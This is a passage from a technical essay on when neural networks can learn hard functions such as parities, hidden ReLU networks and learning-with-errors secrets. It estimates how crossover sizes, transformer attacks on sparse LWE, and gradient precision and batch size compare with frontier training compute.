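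The other model was a small transformer. When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data, the largest n the transformer could learn rose from 14 with 2,400 examples to 20 with 240,000. This hundredfold increase in data and computation added three relevant bits. Frontier compute currently grows fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years. At n = 22, with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps, the transformer reached only 70 per cent accuracy on new inputs.

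At n = 16, both models learned the correct function from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, so neither was simply memorising.

More data without more steps made the transformer worse. With 10,000 steps, it learned parities up to n = 16 from 8,000 repeated examples, but failed above n = 10 when every example was new. Paren found that the transformer hadn't fit even the new training data in those steps, so the extra variety had slowed optimisation. In another comparison, the transformer did worse after all three scaling variables increased. The width factor and the number of steps had only doubled, while the data had grown thirtyfold.

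These models were tiny and learned only parities, but the results show that the benefit of a larger run depends on how the developer divides the increase between data and steps. The two architectures can't be ranked on parities in general from these results, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network and used different training settings.

### Almost-full parities and the choice of starting weights

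The statistical query bound depends on the number of candidate subsets, which is the same for k bits as for n − k, since choosing k bits to include is the same as choosing n − k to leave out. With n = 1,000, there are as many parities of 990 bits as of 10, only 1,000 parities of 999 bits, and one parity of all 1,000. The bound is greatest when k is half of n and becomes trivial as k approaches n. Abbe and Sandon's earlier theorem therefore requires both k and n − k to grow.

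Whether gradient descent learns these almost-full parities depends on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) first considers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights each start at +1 or −1 at random. The weighted sum at a neuron is then n minus twice the number of positions where its weights and the input disagree. Each disagreement flips the sign of the input's parity relative to the parity of the weights, so the sum already determines the answer, and training only has to combine the neurons' outputs correctly.

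Abbe and colleagues prove that this takes a single step of full gradient descent on the output weights. For full parity, on the order of n⁴ hidden neurons are enough with the standard ReLU activation, which replaces negative sums with zero, and n² are enough if the activation also has an upper limit. When the parity leaves out two bits, their bound for ReLU neurons rises to n⁶. With n = 1,000 and constants of 1, these widths are 10^12, 10^6 and 10^18. All three widths grow polynomially in n, but a network with 10^18 neurons is far larger than anyone can train. The bounds don't show that so many neurons are necessary, and fewer may be enough.

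The result is fragile. Developers usually draw starting weights from a continuous distribution, such as the Gaussian bell curve, and the weighted sum is then no longer a simple count. Abbe and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian starting weights, the network does no better than guessing after polynomially many steps on any parity of at least half the bits. The proof assumes:

- uniformly random inputs;
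- a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose width is polynomial in n;
- the correlation loss, which rewards outputs with the same sign as the label;
- gradients averaged over the full distribution, with some random noise added.

Abbe and colleagues also study weights of ±1 with a Gaussian perturbation. The network still learns the full parity if the perturbation's standard deviation is at most of order 1/n. For a sufficiently large constant standard deviation, they show that the gradient signal in the hidden layer is exponentially small. They leave the range in between open. The abstract of the 2025 conference version makes the positive claim for all almost-full parities, but that version's analysis of perturbed weights is also restricted to the full parity.

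Shoshani and Shamir make nearly the same assumptions in their theorem on fixed parities, which covers any parity with more relevant bits than their threshold. Their noise is random, whereas the statistical query model allows an adversary to choose the errors. The central step of their proof measures how strongly a majority vote with random weights correlates with a parity of k bits. With equal weights, the correlation can be as large as order 1/√k, or about 0.1 for k = 100. With Gaussian weights, its mean square is below 6e^(−k/4), so for k = 100 the typical correlation is below 0.00001, and the gradient is similarly small.

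In this setting, k is the size parameter, even when there is only one candidate subset. The general bound does not apply to almost-full parities, but they remain hard for a common type of network with common starting weights. Changing the starting weights to random signs requires no extra computation and makes the full parity learnable in polynomial time. Without this change, learning it would take exponential compute. Neither theorem covers deep transformers or networks already trained on other data.

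### Inputs and targets that give partial signals

The proof that a nearly correct guess predicts no better than chance assumes uniformly random inputs. Real inputs are rarely uniform, and their regularities can reveal which bits matter. Barak and colleagues cite work by Amit Daniely and Eran Malach in which the relevant bits always all have the same value. Gradient descent can then find them efficiently, because this agreement distinguishes them from the other bits.

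Structure in the inputs can also remove the dependence on n. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), the label is the parity of three hidden variables, and the inputs form clusters around these variables. Once the input dimension was large enough, increasing it further had essentially no effect on how many fresh examples SGD needed to train a network with 1,000 hidden neurons. Extra inputs of this kind repeat information about the three variables, while extra uniformly random bits only increase the number of wrong subsets.

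The target function may also let a network learn the relevant bits in stages. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is ±1, contains the parity of three bits, but x₁ alone correlates with the output, so a network can find that bit first. Given x₁, it can find x₂, and then x₃. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that training time depends on the largest number of new bits that a network must find at once. That number is one for this sum and three for the parity of three bits alone. Training on written-out steps can similarly reduce this number by supplying a signal for each part of the answer.

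The number of relevant bits overstates the difficulty when a learner gets a signal from identifying only some of them. A function of 50 bits that a network can learn one bit at a time may be much easier to learn than a parity of ten bits. As a measure of difficulty, k should count only the bits that the learner has to identify together before it gets any signal.

### Reachable sizes

For a parity without such help, the number of subsets gives a rough crossover size. Suppose testing a subset takes 1,000 operations, about enough to compute the parity of 10 bits on 100 examples. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, testing all 2.6×10^23 subsets takes 2.6×10^26 operations, about half the reference budget. An eleventh relevant bit multiplies the number of subsets by 90, and compute growing fivefold a year takes about 2.8 years to grow that much.

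With n = 100 and k = 50, there are 10^29 subsets, and testing them takes 10^32 operations, which is 200,000 times the reference budget. This is infeasible today, but a budget growing fivefold a year would be large enough in seven and a half years. With n = 200 and k = 100, it would take about fifty years.

The next table keeps k fixed and gives the largest n for which the reference budget covers every subset, again at 1,000 operations each.

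| Relevant bits (k) | Largest n, reference budget | Largest n, a year later | Years for n to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.9 |
| 3 | 144 million | 247 million | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 million | 2.8 million | 1.7 |
| 6 | 26,700 | 34,900 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1,070 | 1,250 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 137 | 147 | 9.1 |

If n stays fixed instead, the largest k up to half of n is as follows.

| Input bits (n) | Largest k, reference budget | Fivefold budget | Thousandfold budget |
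|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 27 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 million | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These figures describe an exhaustive search that uses the whole compute budget on one parity. Gradient training usually needs more compute per candidate, and a real run has to learn many other things, so the sizes a network reaches in practice should be smaller. The pattern of growth would be similar, because the compute needed still rises roughly as n^k.

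Adding parameters, data or compute changes neither n nor k. A longer context can raise n if the relevant bits could be anywhere in it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's context grew from 4,000 positions to a million during training. That increase multiplies the number of ways to choose four positions by about four billion, which would offset more than thirteen years of compute growth. The task alone determines k. Scaling quickly raises the n that training can handle when k is small and fixed, but it raises the reachable k very slowly. At n = 1,000, a thousand times the reference budget adds one relevant bit.

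## Input dimension: hidden neural networks and lattice problems

Parity functions take bits as inputs, but another family of hardness bounds concerns inputs made of real numbers. A small neural network that the learner cannot inspect labels each input. These bounds have two size parameters, the input dimension d (the number of real values in each input) and the number of hidden units in the network.

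### Learning an unseen network

The unseen network, or target network, has one hidden layer of m units. Its output on an input x is

a₁·relu(w₁·x) + … + a_m·relu(w_m·x),

where each w is a list of d weights, each a is a single weight, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The d entries of x are independent draws from the Gaussian bell curve. The learner sees many inputs with the target network's outputs and has to produce a function with a small mean squared error. It does not have to recover the weights, and it can be a network of any size and shape.

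Goel and colleagues construct target networks that behave like parities. With four hidden units, their construction gives a function of two inputs:

f(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

The sign of f is the sign of x₁x₂, and its size is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. Reversing the sign of either one reverses the sign of the output, and a Gaussian input is equally likely to take either sign. So f has zero correlation with any function that ignores x₁ or x₂, including the same construction on any other pair of inputs. As with parities, a learner that correctly guesses only one of the two inputs gets no signal that the guess is right.

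In general, the construction uses m hidden units to compute a function of log₂ m inputs. With d = 1,000 and m = 1,024, the target depends on 10 inputs, so there are 2.6×10^23 candidates, the same as the number of 10-bit parities on 1,000 inputs. This gives the earlier lower bound of d^Ω(log m) queries, where each query returns the average of the output times some function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared error needs only queries of this kind. The bound holds for every learner architecture, including networks far larger than the target.

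### Input dimension and target size

*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger bound for the same class of targets. A learner restricted to the same queries needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or averages accurate to within d^−Ω(m), which take d^Ω(m) examples to compute. The exponent now depends on the number of hidden units, m, rather than on its logarithm.

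The hard targets depend on only two directions in the d-dimensional space. On the plane those directions span, the hidden units combine so that the output has zero correlation with every low-degree polynomial, and each additional pair of units cancels one more degree. Each target has its own randomly chosen plane. Two random planes in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the correlation between two targets is roughly the small overlap between their planes raised to a power that grows with m.

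Suppose d = 1,000 and the unstated constant in each exponent is 1. The bound of Goel and colleagues then reaches the reference budget when the target network has about 480 hidden units, and the bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues reaches it at about nine. If the constant is 0.1, these sizes become 2^89 and 89. Neither paper gives the constants, so the bounds don't determine which of these sizes is closest to the truth.

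The input dimension matters much less when the target is small. With m = 4 and a constant of 1, the stronger bound reaches the reference budget only when d is about 4.7 million. Both bounds are polynomial in d for any fixed m, so they are superpolynomial in d only if the target network grows with d. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the first algorithm that learns every such target in polynomial time when m is constant.

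The signs of the output weights also matter. If every a is positive, the hidden units can't cancel one another. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a learner can then estimate the target's second moments, the average of the output times each product of two inputs. After a correction for the average output, these are positive along directions the target uses and zero along perpendicular ones. The learner keeps the m directions where they are largest and searches within them. This takes time polynomial in d, plus a term that depends only on m and the permitted error.

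*Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2019) proves a lower bound for learning polynomials of degree r on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and shows that gradient descent nearly attains it. Gradient descent learns these polynomials with about d^O(r) hidden units and examples, while statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(r) queries, even though about r log d examples contain enough information to identify the target. The paper also proves that gradient descent learns the low-degree parts of a function faster than the high-degree parts. Degree is the size parameter that makes learning hard here, because the bounds grow exponentially in r but only polynomially in d when r is fixed.

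### Bounds that rest on cryptography

A statistical query bound doesn't cover methods that work with individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction (described below). To cover every polynomial-time method, theorists start from a problem that cryptographers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and show that an efficient learner could be used to solve it. These results are conditional, since nobody has proved that the problem is hard.

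Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, start from local pseudorandom generators. Such a generator turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer string in which each bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the longer string from random bits. The argument runs as follows:

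1. Treat each output bit as a labelled example. The input says which seed positions the bit depends on, and the label is the bit itself.
2. The unknown seed then determines a single rule that maps inputs to labels.
3. A learner for such rules could train on some of the bits and predict the rest.
4. Nobody can predict truly random bits, so successful prediction would reveal that the string came from the generator.

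With this method, they show that networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs. They also consider rules that output yes only if an input passes k separate linear tests. If the input distribution can be anything, learning these rules takes time of order n^(βk), where n is the number of input bits. A published conjecture about one specific generator allows β = 1/11. With n = 1,000 and a leading constant of 1, the learning time reaches the reference budget at about 98 tests. Papers in this literature rarely give a number for the constant in the exponent, but this value rests on a conjecture and the bound assumes a worst-case input distribution.

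Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, reduce the depth to two hidden layers. Their construction applies a hard function of bits, such as a parity, to the signs of Gaussian inputs. Near zero, a network can only approximate the sign function, so part of the target network detects inputs close to zero and sets the output to nearly zero. They prove a superpolynomial lower bound for all statistical query algorithms without any assumption, and another for all polynomial-time algorithms if the learning with rounding problem is hard. The target network again grows polynomially with d. Chen and colleagues also cite an algorithm that learns target networks of any depth if they have no bias terms (the constants that units add to their weighted sums). Its running time is polynomial in d, multiplied by a possibly enormous factor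 that depends only on the target's size and the permitted error.

A third theorem in the same paper shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks above a certain constant depth remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose inputs and see the target's output on each. Someone copying a model through its public interface has this kind of access.

None of these results concerns a single known function, and the query bounds don't cover plain SGD. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) addresses both gaps for one function, the remainder when the sum of d inputs, each +1 or −1, is divided by 8. A fully connected network treats an input and its negative alike if its random starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. If SGD could train it to compute this function, SGD could also train it to compute a version with the signs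 of some inputs secretly flipped. Learning that version is as hard as learning parities from noisy labels, so if that problem is hard, SGD fails on the original function when its labels are noisy.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà also prove a bound for targets that depend on a fixed set of inputs while d grows. With a constant step size and a constant amount of added noise, gradient descent needs at least on the order of d^L steps, where L is the largest number of relevant inputs it has to identify together. They caution that real data usually lacks the symmetries their proofs require, so the results may not apply to it.

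### Learning with errors

Cryptographers have done more concrete work on learning with errors (LWE) than on any other lattice problem, and researchers have trained transformers on it directly. The task is to recover a secret list of n whole numbers from many samples. Each sample contains n random numbers and an answer, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by the secret's entries, plus a small random error. All arithmetic is modulo q, so only the remainder after division by q counts. If q is 97 and the secret is (1, 0, 1), the random numbers (40, 12, 70) have the weighted sum 110, which leaves a remainder of 13. With an error of 2, the answer is 15.

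Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would recover the secret vector from about n samples. With them, no known classical or quantum algorithm can recover it in polynomial time for suitable choices of n, q and the error size, according to *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025). This is why the US government has standardised encryption based on learning with errors, such as CRYSTALS-Kyber, to replace systems that quantum computers could break. Learning with rounding is a variant that rounds the answer instead of adding a random error.

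The secret's length n is the input dimension, and its number of nonzero entries h corresponds to the number of relevant bits. Kyber's secrets have entries between −3 and 3, and about 69 per cent of them are nonzero. Some systems for computing on encrypted data use secrets whose entries are only 0 and 1, or only −1, 0 and 1, because they are faster to work with. Designers may also make these secrets sparse, with few nonzero entries, and machine-learning attacks have recovered secrets of this sparse kind only.

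### Transformers trained on learning with errors

SALSA, a series of attacks that began in 2022, trains a transformer to predict a sample's answer from its random numbers. If the predictions become better than chance, the transformer has learned something about the secret. To find one entry of a secret made of 0s and 1s, the attacker adds q/2 to the corresponding random number and compares the predictions before and after the change. The two predictions should differ by about q/2 if the entry is 1 and be roughly equal if it is 0.

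The first version recovered secrets with n up to 128 and three nonzero entries, according to *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026). *NoMod* (2025) gives the limit as four nonzero entries. Even with four, there are only 10.7 million possible secrets at n = 128, which a laptop can test one by one.

Alfarano and colleagues repeated this test with n = 64, using much more data and showing each example several times. The table gives the fewest training examples, counting repeats, with which the transformer recovered at least one of three secrets from noisy samples.

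| Nonzero entries (h) | Possible secrets | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41,664 | at most 1 million |
| 4 | 635,376 | 16 million |
| 5 | 7.6 million | 400 million |
| 6 | 75 million | 1 billion |

The experiments tried only a few amounts of data, so the counts are rough, but the number of examples needed rises about as fast as the number of possible secrets. Training also took far more computation than testing every secret would. A transformer of the size used most often, about 3 million parameters, needs roughly 10^18 operations to process a billion examples of 64 numbers each. Testing all 75 million secrets at 1,000 operations each takes less than 10^11.

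Later versions recover much larger secrets because they simplify the samples before training. Lattice reduction, a standard technique in cryptanalysis, adds and subtracts samples so that many of the random numbers become small. The sum then rarely exceeds q, which helps because transformers do poorly mainly when the sum wraps around q many times. The reduction also increases the error in each answer. With this step, PICANTE (2023) reached n = 350 and FRESCA (2024) reached n = 1,024.

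Reduction leaves some positions unreduced, and the difficulty depends mostly on how many nonzero entries the secret has there. Earlier attacks in the series recovered at most three of these entries. Alfarano and colleagues recovered up to eight, then found the remaining entries by a form of linear regression. The next table gives the largest secrets of 0s and 1s that they recovered. Its last column counts the ways to place the unreduced nonzero entries among the unreduced positions.

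| n | Bits in q | Nonzero entries (h) | Unreduced positions | Nonzero entries there | Possible placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 14 | 143 | 5 | 460 million |
| 256 | 20 | 70 | 34 | 8 | 18 million |
| 512 | 28 | 12 | 224 | 5 | 4.5 billion |
| 512 | 41 | 75 | 46 | 7 | 54 million |

Alfarano and colleagues calculate that an exhaustive search for the secret in the last row would take 10^91 attempts. After reduction, the part that the transformer has to learn has 54 million possibilities, so neither n nor h measures the difficulty of the training problem. The attack also succeeds more often when fewer nonzero entries fall in unreduced positions. With n = 256 and a 20-bit q, it recovers an estimated 98 per cent of secrets with 33 nonzero entries and 38 per cent of those with 70.

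The data took about 42 million CPU hours to prepare. At ten billion operations a second per CPU, this is 1.5×10^21 operations, or about 1/330,000 of the reference budget. Each transformer trained for around five days on a single graphics processor. A frontier developer could therefore run a far larger attack, but the results suggest that it matters what is scaled. Increasing the transformer's width from 256 to 1,024 and its depth from 4 layers to 12 did not reduce the number of guesses needed to find the secret.

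More data helped, especially when the transformer trained on it repeatedly. For one secret with 70 nonzero entries, the fitted curves imply roughly 450,000 guesses after 400 million examples if every example is new, and about 12,000 if each appears five times. Alfarano and colleagues fitted these curves to a single secret and leave wider tests to future work.

These attacks do not threaten Kyber, because they need sparse secrets and reduction works poorly when q is small. In Saxena and colleagues' data sets for n = 512, reduction shrinks the typical size of the random numbers by 60 per cent with a 41-bit q, but only 10 per cent with a 12-bit q, the size Kyber uses.

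Cryptographers also dispute whether the machine-learning attacks beat older ones. An earlier benchmark ranked SALSA above the primal attack, a long-established method based on lattice reduction. It ranked Cool and Cruel, a related method that guesses the unreduced entries by exhaustive search, above both. Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2025) reply in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and new benchmarks for sparse LWE* that a correctly configured primal attack outperforms Cool and Cruel. In slides on the work, Kirshanova claims only that a version of the primal attack is about as fast and needs fewer samples. Neither comparison includes the 2026 attack, which Alfarano and colleagues compare with Cool and Cruel in three settings. It recovers denser secrets in two and equally dense ones in the third.

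### Security levels as operation counts

Cryptographers have to choose an actual n and q, so they can't rely on a statement that holds only "for all sufficiently large n". They estimate how many operations each known attack would take at those values and increase the parameters until even the fastest attack would take too many. A system has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations. This is about 7×10^11 times the reference budget, and a budget that grew fivefold a year would reach it in about 17 years at one operation per guess, or about 21 years at 1,000 operations per guess. For 256-bit security, it would take about 72 years even at one operation per guess.

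A security level is an estimate based on known attacks, and a better attack lowers it. With n = 512, the transformer attack recovers some secrets with 75 nonzero entries. A designer who considered only exhaustive search might regard a secret with just 23 as safe, because there are more than 2^128 ways to place them. The level therefore depends on how hard people have looked for better attacks, and few learning problems have received as much scrutiny as LWE.

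The counts also don't carry over automatically to learning problems derived from cryptography. Chen and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner for their networks would give an algorithm for learning with rounding that runs in quasipolynomial time, such as n^(log n). This slowdown doesn't matter to an asymptotic theorem, but it could absorb most of a 128-bit margin at a particular size. To calculate how many operations it takes to learn a target network with d = 1,000, someone would have to track every constant and every increase in size in the proof.

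### Input dimension in a language model

In the theorems, d is the number of independent values in an input, any of which could matter to the target. No single quantity in a language model corresponds to it. The candidates include:

- **Vocabulary.** A model typically distinguishes 100,000 or more tokens, so one token carries about 17 bits.
- **Embedding width.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro represents each token as 7,168 numbers.
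- **Context.** A question of 200 tokens takes about 3,300 bits to write down, and a context of a million tokens takes about 17 million.
- **Relevant directions.** The hard targets above depend on only two directions, or on log₂ m inputs, however large d is.

Embedding width is a property of the learner, even though it looks most like d because it is the length of a list of real numbers. If a developer doubles the width to 14,336, each token gets a longer list of numbers, but the set of distinct tokens and the correct answers stay the same. The lower bounds depend on the correlations between candidate targets. These correlations are averages over the original inputs, so they don't change either. A wider model has more parameters, which lets it make more queries per training step, but the lower bounds stay the same. Widening the learner also doesn't change m, the number of hidden units in the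 target network.

Width could act as an input dimension inside the model, where a later layer has to find a relevant direction among the 7,168 numbers it receives from the previous layer. For a target with four hidden units, d^4 is then about 2.6×10^15, far below the reference budget. If the exponent constant is 1, the stronger bound reaches the budget at about seven hidden units. This comparison is loose because the earlier layers train at the same time and can rearrange their outputs.

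As with parities, a longer context raises d only if the relevant tokens could be anywhere in it.

Text also differs from the random inputs in the proofs. Chen and colleagues extend their results to other distributions, but only those in which the entries of an input are independent and symmetric around zero. Words meet neither condition. In the example with four hidden units, suppose that x₁ is positive 90 per cent of the time. The output then has the same sign as x₂ in 90 per cent of cases, so a learner can find x₂ without knowing x₁, and then look for x₁.

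Some text does resemble the inputs in the theorems. Well-encrypted messages look like uniformly random bits to anyone without the key, and a training corpus may contain many of them. Training on more of these messages doesn't help a model learn to decrypt unless they share a key, because each new key is a new secret to learn.

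## Numerical precision and batch size

The bounds for parities and hidden networks set a minimum number of statistical queries, (dτ² − 1)/2, which vanishes as the tolerance τ approaches zero. They therefore constrain gradient training only if the training computation loses small differences in the gradient. How much it loses depends on the batch size b and the gradient precision ρ, the smallest difference in a gradient value that the computation can register.

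### Worst-case error and sampling error

The lower bounds depend on the SQ oracle being allowed to return any value within τ of the true average. When a query's correlation with the target is smaller than τ, the oracle can return zero, and the learner gets no information.

The error in an average over a real batch comes instead from random sampling. If the values lie between −1 and 1, an average over b random examples typically misses the true average by up to about 1/√b. These errors cancel out over many batches, and each one carries information about the examples in its batch. Shoshani and Shamir point out that SQ bounds therefore don't apply directly to gradient descent or SGD.

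Researchers often ignore this difference and treat τ as 1/√N for N examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) uses this rule to turn a query bound into an estimate of the data needed. For one class of targets with input dimension d, a learner needs a tolerance of about d^(−p/4), where p is the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with the target. The rule then gives d^(p/2) examples, or a million for d = 1,000 and p = 4. But this bound covers only queries that average the label times a function of the input. Two consecutive updates on the same batch can in effect transform the label, which such queries can't do.

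*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls the link between SQ bounds and SGD a heuristic, since no theorem extends the bounds to every natural algorithm. It describes a problem for which the SQ bound predicts that the number of examples grows polynomially in d, while SGD needs only about log d. That error is large, but it isn't a case where the bound predicts superpolynomial growth for a problem that is actually easy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the bounds fit best when training follows the gradient over the whole data distribution, with random noise added.

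### Two results on parity

In *On the universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon explain how SGD on their special networks can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, provided that SGD processes one example at a time. One part of the network stores memory bits in its weights, and the other computes how to update them from their current values and the new example. Abbe and Sandon choose the starting weights so that each gradient step makes exactly those updates. To learn a parity, the network can store the equations for Gaussian elimination in its memory.

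This construction tolerates noise of up to 1/(n²t) in each weight at every step, where n is the number of input bits and t is the number of examples the imitated algorithm uses. For n = 100 and t = 120, that is about 8×10^−7.

In their second result, Abbe and Sandon show that gradient descent on a network of polynomial size fails to learn parities when gradients are averaged over the full distribution, even if the noise is exponentially small. At n = 1,000, the theorem's formulas allow noise with a standard deviation of only 2^−50, or about 10^−15, and up to 2^100 steps. The theorem holds only for sufficiently large n, though, and doesn't establish that 1,000 is large enough.

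The two results differ because of averaging. When the gradients for a parity are averaged over all inputs, they cancel almost completely, so a tiny amount of noise hides what is left. The same noise on the labels would be harmless, because rounding each label to the nearest valid value would remove it. Noise alone does not explain the difference, since single-example SGD succeeds with far more of it.

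For batches of intermediate size, Abbe and Sandon prove that accuracy is at most about

½ + (J/σ)(1/b + c)^(1/4).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and c is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. J is the total size of the gradients over a training run with random labels. The term 1/b appears because even uncorrelated functions agree by chance on a finite batch.

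With b = 4 million and c close to zero, the limit is about ½ + 0.022 J/σ. It is informative only when J is less than about 22σ. A frontier run makes hundreds of thousands of updates and has little noise apart from rounding, so J is probably far larger than 22σ.

### The border between the two regimes

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, locate the border more precisely. They model a training step as follows:

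1. Draw b fresh, independent examples, compute the gradient on each, and clip every entry to between −1 and 1.
2. Average the clipped gradients.
3. Round each entry to a multiple of ρ, with an error of at most 3ρ/4. With q bits of precision, ρ = 2^−q.
4. Use the result to update the weights.

For T updates, p parameters and any permitted increase in error δ, two of the four parts of their main theorem set the border:

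- **Fine precision.** If bρ < 1/8, then for every learning algorithm that uses m examples, there is a model and a choice of starting weights with which SGD has an expected error at most δ higher. This takes on the order of mn/δ updates. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time and ρ is also below 1/12, the model can be a neural network of polynomial size.
- **Coarse precision.** If bρ² > C log(Tp/δ) for some constant C, then an SQ algorithm with Tp queries and a tolerance of ρ/8 can match SGD to within δ.

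The power of SGD between the two conditions is an open question. If ρ is a sixteenth of an SQ algorithm's tolerance, SGD on a suitable model can always do at least as well as that algorithm.

One example contributes at most 1/b to the average, so bρ compares the rounding step with a single example's contribution. In the fine regime, the rounding step is small enough that individual examples can affect training. The sampling error is about 1/√b, so bρ² is the square of the ratio between the rounding step and the sampling error. In the coarse regime, the rounding step is large enough to hide even the sampling error.

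The proof for fine precision recovers single examples from averages. Suppose one gradient entry gives the fraction of a batch of b examples whose first bit is 1. The exact fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so the exact count can be recovered if the error is below 1/(2b). The procedure chooses a first bit at random in proportion to the counts, then takes a new batch and counts the second bits of the examples that start with the chosen bit, and so on. With uniformly random inputs and a batch of 4 million, only about one example still matches after 22 bits. Once exactly one matches, every remaining average is either 0 or 1/b, which gives the rest of that example's bits. Recovering an example takes at most 10(n + 1) batches on average, and with enough examples the model can run Gaussian elimination.

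### A batch of four million

The next table applies the theorem to a batch of 4 million examples. The proof gives a value for the constant C. With a million updates, a trillion parameters and δ = 0.1, the coarse-precision part applies only if bρ² exceeds about 5,800.

| Bits of precision | bρ | bρ² | What the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 15,600 | No more powerful than SQ |
| 8 | 15,600 | 61 | Open |
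| 16 | 61 | 0.0009 | Open |
| 24 | 0.24 | 1.4×10^−8 | Open |
| 25 | 0.12 | 3.6×10^−9 | Can imitate any learning algorithm |

With the constants included, 8 bits and 24 bits are both in the open range. Growth rates alone might suggest that 61 is large and 0.24 is small, which would put 8 bits in one regime and 24 bits in the other. At 8 bits, the rounding step is about eight times the typical sampling error, but the proof requires a factor of about 76 because it has to cover all 10^18 gradient values in the run at once.

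Even where the SQ bound applies, it rules out learning only above a crossover size. At 4 bits, the tolerance τ is 1/128, and the run makes 10^18 queries. The bound, (dτ² − 1)/2, exceeds that number when the number of candidate targets, d, is above about 3×10^22. With 1,000 input bits, this rules out reliably learning parities of 10 relevant bits but not of 9.

The fine-precision regime also requires many updates. To learn a parity of 100 bits from 120 recovered examples with δ = 0.1, the construction uses about 2.4 million updates, seven times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have made at its largest batch size. At 4 million examples per update, it would read about 10^13 examples to recover the 120 it needs. For 1,000 bits, it needs about 200 million updates. The neural-network version needs a polynomial number of parameters, but the theorem doesn't specify the polynomial.

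### Applying the theorem to a real run

The theorem uses the same rounding step for large and small values. Computers usually store gradients as floating-point numbers, whose spacing is roughly proportional to the value's size. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 8 significant bits, and the standard 32-bit format keeps 24. For a parity, the true average is close to zero, and an average over 4 million examples is typically around 0.0005. Near that value, BF16 numbers are about 4×10^−6 apart, or a thousandth of the 0.004 step in the table's 8-bit row. Using this spacing as ρ gives a bρ of 15 and a bρ² of about 0.00006, which is still in the open range but much nearer to the fine end.

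The format used to add up the gradients also matters. Suppose a program adds 4 million values of +1 or −1. If the running total has only 8 significant bits, adding 1 no longer changes it once it reaches 256. With 24 bits, the total stays exact up to about 16.8 million. A run that multiplies 4-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32-bit format therefore doesn't have a gradient precision of 4 bits. It isn't equivalent to a 24-bit run either, because rounding the inputs has already changed each product.

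It is also unclear what counts as an example. The theorem assumes that the b examples are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. If each sequence counts as one example, a batch of four million tokens in sequences of 4,000 has b = 1,000. The fine-precision regime would then require 13 bits, and no precision would satisfy the coarse condition, because ρ can't exceed 1.

Reusing data weakens the coarse-precision part further. When every update uses the same m examples, Abbe and colleagues' proof that training is no more powerful than SQ requires mρ² to exceed a multiple of Tp, rather than a multiple of log(Tp). For a million updates of a trillion parameters, m would have to be at least of order 10^18, about 30,000 times the number of tokens in V4-Pro's training data. Abbe and colleagues expect a similar result for random batches from a fixed data set but don't prove it.

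Finally, they judge SGD by its error under the worst rounding that their rules permit. A real computer follows a fixed or random rounding rule, which may cause less error.

Low-bit formats suggest another way to derive a bound, by limiting how much each example reveals. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) models training that rounds each example's gradient to a few bits and updates one parameter at a time, and concludes that such training fails on parities of k hidden bits. Standard training updates every parameter at each step. This difference matters because Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD with about log n bits per weight fails on parities if it changes many fewer than n/log n weights per step, but can learn them, on a suitable network, if it changes about n.

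### The effect of larger batches and coarser formats

With everything else fixed, removing one bit of precision doubles bρ and quadruples bρ². Increasing the batch from 4 million tokens to V4-Pro's largest, 94.4 million, multiplies both by about 24. If each token counts as an independent example, the fine-precision regime requires 30 bits at the larger batch size instead of 25, and the coarse regime begins at 6 bits instead of 4. As developers use larger batches and coarser formats, they move training towards the regime where SQ bounds apply, which can reinforce a hardness bound. Other kinds of scaling instead increase the resources available to a run.

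Longer sequences work against the trend if each sequence counts as one example. V4-Pro's largest batch would hold about 23,600 sequences of 4,000 tokens each, but only 94 sequences of a million tokens each. With b = 94, the fine-precision regime requires 10 bits.

A larger batch can also help a run learn small parities, because it reduces the sampling error and so makes the weak signals that reveal them easier to detect. In the theorem's model, this benefit largely ends once the sampling error falls below the rounding step, after which detecting weaker signals requires finer precision. At 8 bits of absolute precision, that point comes at a batch size of about 65,000.

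### Whether ordinary training uses single examples this way

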